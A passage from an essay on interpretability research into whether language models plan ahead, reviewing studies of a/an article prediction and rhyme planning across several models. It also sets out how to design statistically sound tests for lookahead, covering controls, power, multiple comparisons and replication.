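The direction may reflect articles more than sound. Kim and Lee labelled the words by the article that usually precedes them, not by their pronunciation. When they asked the models whether an invented word began with a vowel sound, changing the direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. The models may have learned which words take "an" without connecting this to how they answer questions about pronunciation.

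Kim and Lee tested for lookahead by training a linear map on ordinary Wikipedia text, from the hidden state just before an article to the state just after it. In the late layers, the map's top five guesses included the word after the article about 90% of the time. In a much larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they included it 82% of the time, compared with 45% for the word after a randomly chosen token. These figures come only from passages where the model's top predictions for both words were correct, so they describe unusually predictable text.

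Kim and Lee then used the map in reverse to predict the a/an direction in the hidden state before the article. Replacing that part of the state with its average value for the other article reversed the model's choice in 84% to 90% of cases in the small models and 86% in the large one.

This is a much larger effect than anyone has found in readers, and it links the article to information about the coming word. But the intervention worked only in the last few layers. By then the model is about to output the article, so its hidden state has to distinguish "a" from "an" in any case. The researchers may have changed a choice of article the model had already computed, rather than the information it was based on. Comparing their direction with the output vectors for the two articles would help determine which they changed. They acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism through a trained map and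 have not identified the exact computation.

### A proposed test: force the other article

When the researcher supplies the wrong article, the model is in the same position as a reader who expects "kite" and sees "an". Unlike the reader in an EEG experiment, the model can then continue the sentence.

Hanna and Ameisen have already run part of this test. After the wrong article, the most successful models still produced the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, in phrases like "a accountant". But Hanna and Ameisen checked only whether the next word was the expected noun, so "a certified accountant" and "a bookkeeper" would both count as failures. A fuller test would let the model finish the phrase and count these outcomes separately.

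| Continuation after a forced "a" | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| "a accountant" | The noun is strong enough to override the article |
| "a certified accountant" | The noun survives, and the model inserts a word that makes the article fit |
| "a bookkeeper" | The model changes the noun, or had not selected one |

"A certified accountant" would be the most informative result, because the adjective has to fit both the article before it and the noun after it. Models sometimes add adjectives anyway, so the test needs a baseline. To get one, the researcher could also supply "an" or "the" and count how often an adjective precedes the same noun. Only an increase after the wrong article would suggest that the model added the adjective to keep the noun. The researcher would also need to run the test in the other direction, with "an" before nouns that take "a", because fewer English adjectives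 begin with a vowel sound.

Generating thousands of continuations would take little compute, but the number of different descriptions would limit the precision, as the number of sentences did in the EEG studies. If the rate of inserted adjectives varied between descriptions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over the 105 existing "an" descriptions would have a standard error of about 3 points.

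Even if the model keeps the noun after "a", this doesn't show that it had represented the noun at "is", because the description remains in the prompt and the model could work out "accountant" after reading the article. The test should therefore also remove the "accountant" features at "is", supply "a", and compare the continuations with those produced after removing equally active features for an unrelated noun. If "certified accountant" became rarer only when the "accountant" features were removed, the earlier representation must have helped cause the later noun. If nothing changed, the model might have worked the noun out again, or the researcher might have missed some of the features.

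Experimenters could give human volunteers the same task by asking them to continue "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly an". Answers like "old kite" would support the explanation that readers can still expect a kite after seeing "an", while answers like "airplane" would count against it.

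## Tests of rhyme planning across models

The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word, so the a/an test can detect lookahead of just one word. Rhyme can be used to test for longer lookahead, because the first line of a couplet fixes the sound at the end of the second, and the model has to write perhaps half a dozen words before reaching it.

A model could write those words and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last one. This would often work, because so many words rhyme with "night". Or it could choose an ending first and write a line that leads to it. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so a correct rhyme is as weak a sign of lookahead as a correct article. The words before the rhyme are more informative. If the model chose "rabbit" early, some of those words should lead up to it, and replacing the planned word should change them too.

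### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It resembles the transcoders described earlier, except that each feature can contribute to later layers as well as its own. They traced the influences on "rabbit" backwards through the model and found that an important part passed through the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the next line. They had expected the model to improvise, with features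 for sound and meaning combining at the last word.

The team then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature taken from another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also promoted the earlier word "like" by activating features that respond to comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. In this couplet, the same representation therefore influenced both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it, as backward planning requires.

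This is one couplet, which the researchers chose because their method worked on it. They report satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call their case studies existence proofs. They found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan.

### Twenty-five poems

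Lindsey and colleagues also ran a broader test that used a random sample of 25 poems. When they injected the "rabbit" and "green" features, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Counting each poem once gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 84%. Hardly any of these lines would have ended in "rabbit" by chance, so the effect is large.

The 70% figure shows that a word represented at the line break can determine the end of a line. It does not measure how often the model plans its rhymes, because in the 25 poems the researchers inserted a word that nothing in the poem suggested and that usually broke the rhyme. In the carrot couplet, they had instead removed something that the model computed for itself. The finding that about half of the poems had planned-word features is better evidence of how often the model plans unprompted.

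The broader test also did not score the words in between. These words prepare for the ending well in some of the published lines, such as "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit," but barely in others, such as "who tried to be helpful and green." One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either the scoring was looser than the description suggests or the example is misplaced.

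### Does the new line suit the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines, which they obtained by asking the 32-billion-parameter model for couplets on 43 topics. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a true rhyme, or about 80% if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme.

The circuits in the larger models looked different from the one in Claude. Qwen showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line. There it picked up features for the rhyming sound, which then promoted a word that rhymed.

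To change the rhyme, the researchers multiplied the original sound features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is a substantial effect because these models often miss a rhyme even without intervention.

Steering also changed other words in the line, so Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the changes had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from the steered line, but it did so about equally often from either. When they did not steer the completion, the model finished the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly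 60% of the time.

This is evidence against strong backward planning in Qwen, but the test has two weaknesses. The features represented sounds rather than words, and a sound constrains the rest of the line very little. Almost any line can end in some word that rhymes with "night", whereas a specific word such as "rabbit" fits few lines. The first line and the steering were also still present when the model generated the last word, so their influence could have hidden a smaller contribution from the words in between.

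In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did have features for a particular word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these models plan short phrases but not whole lines.

Maar and colleagues tested the words in between differently, in the same 23 models as in the a/an test. They steered the models between ten groups of rhyming words, using vectors calculated in the same way but from first lines instead of questions. For each group, they sampled 50 completions of each of 20 test lines. Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

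The researchers then deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the unsteered model for a new last word. Only the rest of the second line could now indicate which rhyme to use. All the models chose words from the original rhyme group more often than chance for lines written without steering, and from the new group at close to the same rate for steered lines.

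The result for unsteered lines could come from the subject of the poem. A first line about a bird's wing leads to a second line about flight, which might end in "sing" or "wing" even if the model had not prepared a rhyme. Steering is a better test because it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. After such a first line, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "night".

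"Golden" does prepare for "light". But the steering vector came from lines ending in words such as "light" and "night", so it may have carried some of their meaning as well as their sound. The test also removes only the last word, so a model that first represented "light" just before writing "golden" would pass. The experiment is good evidence that lines lead up to their rhymes, but it does not show how early the preparation starts.

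### The last word or the line break

A successful intervention on the hidden state at the last word of the first line does not show whether a model planned its rhyme. Changing the hidden state there is much like changing the word itself, and any model that rhymes has to use that word. Even a model that improvises can look back at it when it needs a rhyme.

The line break has no sound of its own, so if changing its hidden state changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. That information might still be only a copy of the first line's final sound rather than a choice of word.

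Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They also tried to steer these two models toward either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. Steering at the line break changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than it changed the choice of rhyme group. At the line break, these models seem to represent the rhyme sound more strongly than the word itself, whereas the features in Claude appeared to stand for particular words.

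Ma and Rui swapped hidden states between prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". When they replaced the hidden states in every layer at the line break, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of its completions. The other 13 models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, did so in no more than 7%. The same swap at the last word changed the rhyme in 85% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, 76% in the largest Qwen and 75% in the largest Llama. The last-word swap is a positive control, showing that the method can change the rhyme even in models where it had little effect at the line break.

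In Gemma-3-27B, swapping a single layer at the last word worked well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30 of 62, just as swaps at the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the components that copy information from one position to another. When they passed altered information from the last word to the line break through those heads alone, the rhyme switched 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the best swap of a whole layer. Using randomly chosen heads instead had no effect.

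These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. Even if 45% of couplets showed the effect, there would be a 5% chance that none of five pairs would show it (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five failures are therefore weak evidence about couplets in general, particularly since Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of their poems. The null results for Qwen and Llama are more convincing because two studies with larger samples, one by Ma and Rui and one by Maar and colleagues, also found that steering had little effect at the line break.

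Even Gemma-3-27B does not depend entirely on the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to it, the model still planned well using the last word. Blocking only the last word also did little harm, but blocking both made the model rhyme badly. False rhyme information at the line break can thus lead the model to the wrong rhyme, even though the model can rhyme without the true information there. An experiment that only removed this information would have missed most of its influence.

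Ma and Rui did not test backward planning. Their prompts supplied the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they scored only the rhyme.

### Smaller models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes a test of Gemma-2-2B on the carrot prompt, which the model completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." A feature counted as planning only if it promoted a future word before that word appeared, and if suppressing the feature early changed the next word and at least one word in between, and removed the future word. No feature met all these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

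The same procedure can detect planning, as it did in 13 of 60 programming tasks. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the name of the list, which left room for an instruction containing the index "1". When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the instruction. But requiring the next word to change is a strict test for poetry, since a plan to end a line in "habit" need not affect the opening "A". The test also covered only one poem prompt.

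Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters to try to reproduce the position experiment done on Claude. The available tools could not trace features back from a finished rhyme, so Jacopin selected features by the words they promote. On prompts that stopped just before the rhyme, injecting a feature had an effect at the end of the prompt but not at the line break. Randomly chosen features had much smaller effects, but these also occurred mostly at the end. An effect confined to one position is not enough to establish a plan, because a model may be easiest to influence there.

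These prompts left the models almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin also stopped the prompt at the line break and had the models write the whole line. When "around" was injected into Gemma 2 2B, the model began the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about," which still ended in the poem's original rhyme.

The planned measure seemed to show an effect, as the number of lines ending in the rhyme group of "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 (p = 0.03). But many of the new cases ended in "around" itself, repeated from the start of the line. When Jacopin excluded every line containing the injected word, the count fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this recount after seeing the data, but any study that injects a word and then counts its rhymes should make the same check. The published examples from Claude do not have this problem, because the injected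 word appears only at the end.

Jacopin then tested without features, swapping the whole hidden state at the line break between poems that differed only in the last word before the break. In Gemma 2 2B, 11 of 1,260 lines rhymed with the other poem's word, compared with 4 without the swap (p = 0.12). Jacopin estimates that the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%, but it used only seven pairings of poems. The result makes it much less likely that the earlier failures came from selecting the wrong features. It applies only to Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B did not rhyme reliably enough on the prompts the test needed.

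### Which disagreements are real?

| Study | Models | Intervention and position | Measure | Planning condition tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, carrot couplet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress and inject word features at the line break | Last word and words before it | Forward and backward: both found |
| Lindsey and colleagues, 25 poems | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject word features | Line ends in the injected word: 70% | Forward, for inserted words |
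| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Change sound features at the end of the first line | New rhyme: about 40% in larger models; no easier to reach from the altered line | Forward: found; backward: little sign |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Add a steering vector at the last word or line break | New rhyme; new last word without the first line | Forward and backward: both found |
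| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Swap hidden states at the last word or line break | New rhyme; at the line break, 67% in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% elsewhere | Forward only |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* | Gemma-2-2B | Suppress features at earlier positions | Changes to the next, intermediate and future words | Forward and backward: neither found |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Inject word features or, in one model, swap states at the line break | New rhyme: no reliable increase | Forward: not found |

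The main conclusions seem incompatible. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets, and Ma and Rui find that the line break has a causal effect in only one model. Much of this apparent conflict comes from where each team intervened and what it counted. Maar and colleagues' universal result concerns the last word. At the line break, they and Ma and Rui agree that Gemma 3 27B is sensitive to intervention and that Qwen and Llama are not. Only Maar and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, so it does not contradict this agreement.

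The difference between models at the line break is probably real, since it appears when the same researchers apply the same method to several models. Size alone does not explain it, because Gemma 2 9B shows the effect and Llama 70B does not. Tokenizers cannot fully explain it either. Gemma's tokenizer separates the comma from the line break, while Qwen's and Llama's combine them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models still show no effect.

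Backward planning in Qwen is harder to settle. Maar and colleagues found that steered lines led to the new rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The two teams changed the rhyme in different ways, and only one included the first line when measuring the effect on the steered line. Running both measurements on the same steered lines would show whether the findings conflict. I expect the test without the first line to be more sensitive, because fewer other influences compete with the words leading up to the rhyme.

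### What a null result in another model means

The nine laboratories repeated one experiment with the same sentences and readers from a similar population, so their result bore directly on the original claim. The rhyme studies changed the model and usually the method too, which makes them more like the Dutch and German experiments on gender. Language models differ in design and training, so one may plan where another does not. A failure to find planning in Qwen would therefore be very weak evidence against planning in Claude.

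A null result could reflect a real difference between models, a method too weak to find the plan, or an error in the original study. To show that models differ, researchers need to run the same intervention on the same poems in each model, with a positive control. The swaps at the last word and the line break come close to this, but they need to be run on more than five pairs of prompts.

To find out whether a method is weak, researchers can try it on a model where another method has found an effect. Gemma-3-27B is an obvious choice because swapping states at its line break changes most rhymes. If features selected in Jacopin's way did nothing there, their failure in smaller models would mean little. The null result from swapping states in Gemma 2 2B would still stand, because that method has worked elsewhere.

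Results also depend on a method's settings. Jacopin tried Maar and colleagues' steering method on three of their models, and it halved the rhyming rate in one but raised it in another. The steering vectors differed about tenfold in length between models, so the same multiplier produced very different disturbances. Jacopin also used a fixed layer, whereas Maar and colleagues had searched for the best layer and position.

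Only an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself could show that the original claim was wrong, and outsiders cannot run one because the model and its transcoder are proprietary. Anthropic could repeat the injections on new, randomly chosen poems, with random features of equal strength as a control. This would take far fewer poems than the thousand or more readers required to detect a small article effect. If the true success rate is 70%, the injections would succeed in fewer than 10 of 25 poems in only about one of every 2,000 runs of the experiment.

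Such a repetition would still test only inserted words. To test the model's own plans, Anthropic would have to suppress the planned word in every poem where it found one, report the poems where it found none, and check whether the rest of the line changed to suit the new ending.

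## How to design a test for lookahead

Much of the trouble with the 2005 experiment came from ordinary decisions, such as how to average the trials and which of two analyses to publish. Testing a language model for lookahead involves similar decisions, and usually many more. Whether a model represents "accountant" before it emits "an" is a good case to plan in detail, because Hanna and Ameisen have already shown that the relevant features affect which article the model produces.

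### What would count against the claim

The claim to test is that the model plans backward from the noun. If it does, then after "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active, and they make the model write "an" and then "accountant".

Researchers could test this by swapping features. At "is", they switch off the features for "accountant" and switch on those for another noun, at the strength those features have in that noun's own description. They do this once with "bookkeeper", which takes "a", and once with "auditor", which takes "an". If the claim is right, "an" should be less likely after the bookkeeper swap than after the auditor swap. Both swaps disturb the model in much the same way, so subtracting one result from the other should cancel most of the general damage. The auditor swap also tests forward planning, because the noun should change while the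 article stays "an", so a new article can't have caused the new noun.

The researchers also need to decide in advance what result would count against the claim, because a non-significant result can be compatible with both no effect and a small one, as the nine-laboratory study showed. They could choose the smallest difference they would care about, say 3 percentage points, and conclude that the features have no important effect on the article only if the whole 95% interval lies between −3 and 3. An interval from −2 to 12 would be inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test for changes in a model's behaviour that sets such limits beforehand.

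Even a clear null result would apply only to the features that the researchers changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with a minimal example. Two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Switching off one unit changes nothing because the other is enough, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A model that stored "accountant" in two places would produce the same misleading result if the transcoder had found only one of them.

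### Controls for the swap

As a positive control, the researchers supply "the" after "is" and make the swap there, immediately before the noun. "The" fits any noun, so the bookkeeper features should make the model write "bookkeeper". If they don't, the features are too weak or have the wrong label, and a null result at "is" is only weak evidence against lookahead.

It also helps to know the largest possible effect. If the researchers replace the hidden states in every layer at "is" with those from the description of a bookkeeper, the model must give the next token the same probabilities as in that prompt, because it computes them from those states. This result is guaranteed, so it is not evidence for or against planning, but it gives a maximum against which to compare the feature swap. If the full replacement lowers the probability of "an" by 60 percentage points and the feature swap lowers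 it by 15, the features account for about a quarter of the possible change.

A placebo test repeats the entire analysis with two replacement nouns that both take "an", such as "auditor" and "actor". The average difference in the article should be about zero. If it is consistently 4 points, the method can produce a difference unrelated to which article the noun needs. Similarly, the voltage before the article showed a slope that the article could not have caused.

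### A thousand samples from ten prompts

Suppose the researchers run this test on ten prompts, each describing a different noun. For each prompt, they sample 50 continuations after the "auditor" type of swap and 50 after the "bookkeeper" type, which makes 1,000 in all. The model writes "an" in 60% of the first group and 52% of the second, a difference of 8 points. (These numbers are invented.)

If all 1,000 samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

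√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

The 95% interval would run from about 2 to 14 points, and the result would be significant (p ≈ 0.01).

But the differences for the ten prompts were 40, 26, 14, 8, 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 and −8 points. Two prompts supply most of the effect, and the other eight average less than 2 points. The researchers want to know what the model does with nouns in general, and they have tried ten nouns. The standard deviation of the ten differences is 14.9 points, so the standard error is

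14.9 / √10 ≈ 4.7 points

With ten prompts, the interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction, from about −3 to 19 points. The estimate is still 8 points, but it is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.12).

More sampling makes the discrepancy worse. With 5,000 continuations per swap instead of 50, the first formula would give a standard error of 0.3 points. The real one would fall only to about 3.5, because sampling more from the same ten prompts does nothing about the differences between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. Adapted to this example, the standard error is

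SE = √[(τ² + w/K) / n]

where n is the number of prompts, K is the number of samples per swap, τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between prompts, and w is the variance that comes from drawing single samples. The invented data imply a τ of about 11 points and a w of about 4,900 squared points.

The researchers don't need to sample the article, because the model computes the exact probability of "an". Using that probability removes the w/K term. Miller recommends this wherever the answer is a single token. He advises against making the model always choose its most likely token. That also removes randomness, but it can increase the variation between prompts, because it would turn a 51% probability of "an" into 100% and a 49% probability into 0%.

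The table shows roughly how many prompts the test would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, if τ stays at 11 points.

| True difference | One sample per swap | 50 samples per swap | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 620 | 27 | 15 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 70 | 39 |
| 2 points | 9,900 | 440 | 240 |

The smallest figures are slightly too low because the calculation uses a normal distribution. With exact probabilities, the 105 "an" descriptions that Hanna and Ameisen used would be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points. Only 22 of them describe professions, though, so a study of professions alone would need more.

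Five descriptions of an accountant can't substitute for five different nouns. If a model has strong "accountant" features, it will probably have them for all five descriptions and give similar results. The researchers should average the results for each noun first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. In a similar case, Miller found that grouping the 9,622 questions on a reading test by their 588 passages tripled the standard error.

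### Too many ways to run the analysis

The test described so far leaves many decisions open. Suppose researchers can choose among 40 layers of the model, two positions to intervene at, three rules for selecting features, and four intervention strengths. That gives 40 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 960 versions of the analysis. Even if the features had no effect, about 48 of these would be significant at p < 0.05.

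The 960 results would be closely related, since neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. But even if they behaved like only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This risk also applies to a researcher who tries one version, sees nothing, and moves to another layer, because they are searching the same set and will probably stop at the first success.

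Such choices can often change the conclusion in a neighbouring field, where researchers use language models to label data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a re-evaluation in which varying the model and the prompt led to the wrong conclusion for 31% of the hypotheses. Someone who chose the settings in bad faith could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects.

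One remedy is to report every version of the test and correct for the number of versions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to all the comparisons a user runs. The simplest correction would require p < 0.05/960, or about 0.00005, which is too strict when the tests overlap so much.

A better method uses the data to estimate how large an effect a search of this size can produce by chance. If the choice between "bookkeeper" and "auditor" made no difference, it would be arbitrary which result belonged to which swap. The researchers can therefore exchange the two results for about half of the nouns, chosen at random, repeat all 960 analyses, and record the largest effect. Doing this a thousand times shows how large the largest effect tends to be when there is nothing to find. The largest effect in the real data should exceed 95% of these values.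 This takes little computing because it reuses stored results. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls on statisticians to develop methods for the same problem on a larger scale, where researchers screen thousands of neurons for a role in a circuit.

The other remedy is to search on one set of nouns and test on another. The researchers might use 40 nouns to choose the layer, position, feature rule and strength, publish those choices, and then run a single analysis on 240 new nouns. The Dutch experiments on "de" and "het" took this approach with readers, using the first experiment to search and the second to test new readers. New sentences about the same nouns would not be enough, because a second description of an accountant would share any peculiarities of the first.

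Registration is a weaker safeguard for tests of models than for tests of readers. Anyone with an open model can secretly run the supposedly new nouns before registering the plan, whereas a laboratory can't secretly test 80 people in an afternoon. The results would be more convincing if a different group wrote the test nouns after the plan was public, or if the plan named a model that had not yet been released.

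Exploratory work is still needed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and researchers have to look through many layers before they can know which one to preregister.

### What the same method finds in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found "active" spots in its brain because they deliberately did not correct for testing thousands of places. The interpretability paper applies the same idea to language models, using the random-weight networks described earlier as a control for probes.

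To turn this into a significance test, the researchers create B random networks, apply the complete method to each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are just enough to reach p < 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21.

The paper tried this on three kinds of probe. In one test, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Traces of words like "awful" survive in a random network, and a probe may be able to classify a review from those traces alone. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

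In the last test, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Before the model had done any processing, the vectors for the names already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly and clearly beat the random ones by the last layer. So some probe results do pass the comparison with random layers, which separates what the model computes from what was already in its input. In a test for lookahead, this would mean distinguishing a model that represents "accountant" from one that only retains "financial records".

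Features have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input activations. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge which words activate the feature. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

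The scores didn't reflect one difference, which is that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly kept responding to one word or a few. A feature that is active only on the word "accountant" could therefore come from a network that has learned nothing. Hanna and Ameisen's rule is safer because it requires the feature to be active at "is", before "accountant" has appeared. But random networks also mix earlier words into their state at "is", so it is worth checking how many "accountant" features the rule selects in a random network. This would test only the selection of features, not whether they control the article, because a random network doesn't write English.

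*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the direction that each feature adds to the model's state stayed close to a random starting point. The partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of how precisely people could edit the model's behaviour by changing features (0.73 against 0.72). The paper also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. In the more realistic setting, three of the four found only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reconstructed the data fairly well.

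The "close to random" directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a learned component of length 0.6 in a direction of length 1. The result shows that a feature can have a plausible label and change the model's output without being a unit the model uses, but it doesn't show that features are meaningless. In the accountant test, the researchers can rely less on the label and more on whether swapping nouns has the predicted effect on the article.

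Labels can also hide differences between models. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B and another in Llama 3.1 8B that would get the same label because both respond to words rhyming with "night". Only Gemma's is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the model could be preparing the next rhyme.

### Repeating the test

The easiest way to repeat a test is with a new set of prompts, and this is necessary because the circuit that a search finds can change with the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) looked for circuits, the connections a model uses for a task, in three small models doing simple tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. They drew 100 random resamples of the prompts and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections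 in both by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56, which is the score two circuits of 100 connections each would get if they shared about 72. They suggest 0.8, or about 89 shared connections, as a provisional minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the settings could matter even more. In one task, two versions of the method produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections that shared only 3. Both reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%, so a circuit that fits the behaviour may be just one of several that do.

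Some of this instability comes from the method. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of single connections in GPT-2 and found that they typically varied between prompts by about half their average size. When estimated with the usual fast approximation, the effects often varied by more than their average size. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a better approximation, which often made circuits from different samples of prompts more alike and rarely made them less alike. Hanna and Ameisen calculated a separate "accountant" circuit for each prompt, so these percentages don't apply directly to their circuits.

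Prompt wording is a harder problem. Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied verb agreement in GPT-2 and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, but they did not paraphrase the verb task. The accountant test should therefore include several wordings, such as "My sister handles financial records for a living, so she is". Testing more nouns with the same two wordings can't show whether the effect would hold for a third.

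The features depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% were the same across runs. If the "accountant" features control the article with one transcoder but not with another, the result may depend on how the first happened to divide up the model's activity. Training a second transcoder to check this takes a lot of compute, but much less than training a second language model.

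Any general conclusion still requires testing other models. The nine laboratories could generalise to readers because they tested 334 of them. A study of a single model is more like a very precise experiment on one reader, and five sizes from one family are too closely related to represent models in general. In the rhyme experiments, Ma and Rui found a strong effect at the line break in only one of 14 models, so a study of that model alone could have misled researchers about the rest.

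### Where the comparison with readers breaks down

Testing a model avoids some of the problems with human readers. A model's probability for "an" has no electrical noise and doesn't drift, so researchers don't have to choose a baseline. Running the same prompt a thousand times causes no fatigue and doesn't teach the model that "an" often follows. Researchers can also compare two runs that differ only in the swap, whereas a person's first reading of a sentence affects the second. A few hundred nouns could therefore be enough to detect an effect that, at the same relative size, would require a thousand or more human readers.

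Intervening on a model can put it in a state that no text would produce, a problem that EEG researchers don't have. Hanna and Ameisen searched by hand for the intervention strengths in their rhyme experiment, and the factor of −3 gives features negative activations, which their transcoders never produce in normal operation. When they strengthened features for a chosen word in children's stories, too strong an intervention could make the model write the word where it didn't fit, or write only that word. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it.

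An effect at such strengths shows how the features can affect the model, but not how much they contribute without intervention. The swap avoids the most extreme values because it gives the "bookkeeper" features the strength they have in a real description of a bookkeeper, though their combination with the rest of the accountant prompt may still be unusual.

Researchers can make the swap at a quarter, half and all of the features' natural strength, and compare those activations with the range in ordinary text. If the model's choice between "a" and "an" shifts steadily over that range, the features probably influence it in normal use too. If nothing happens until the features reach five times their usual strength, the test has shown only that a large enough push towards "bookkeeper" can produce "a".
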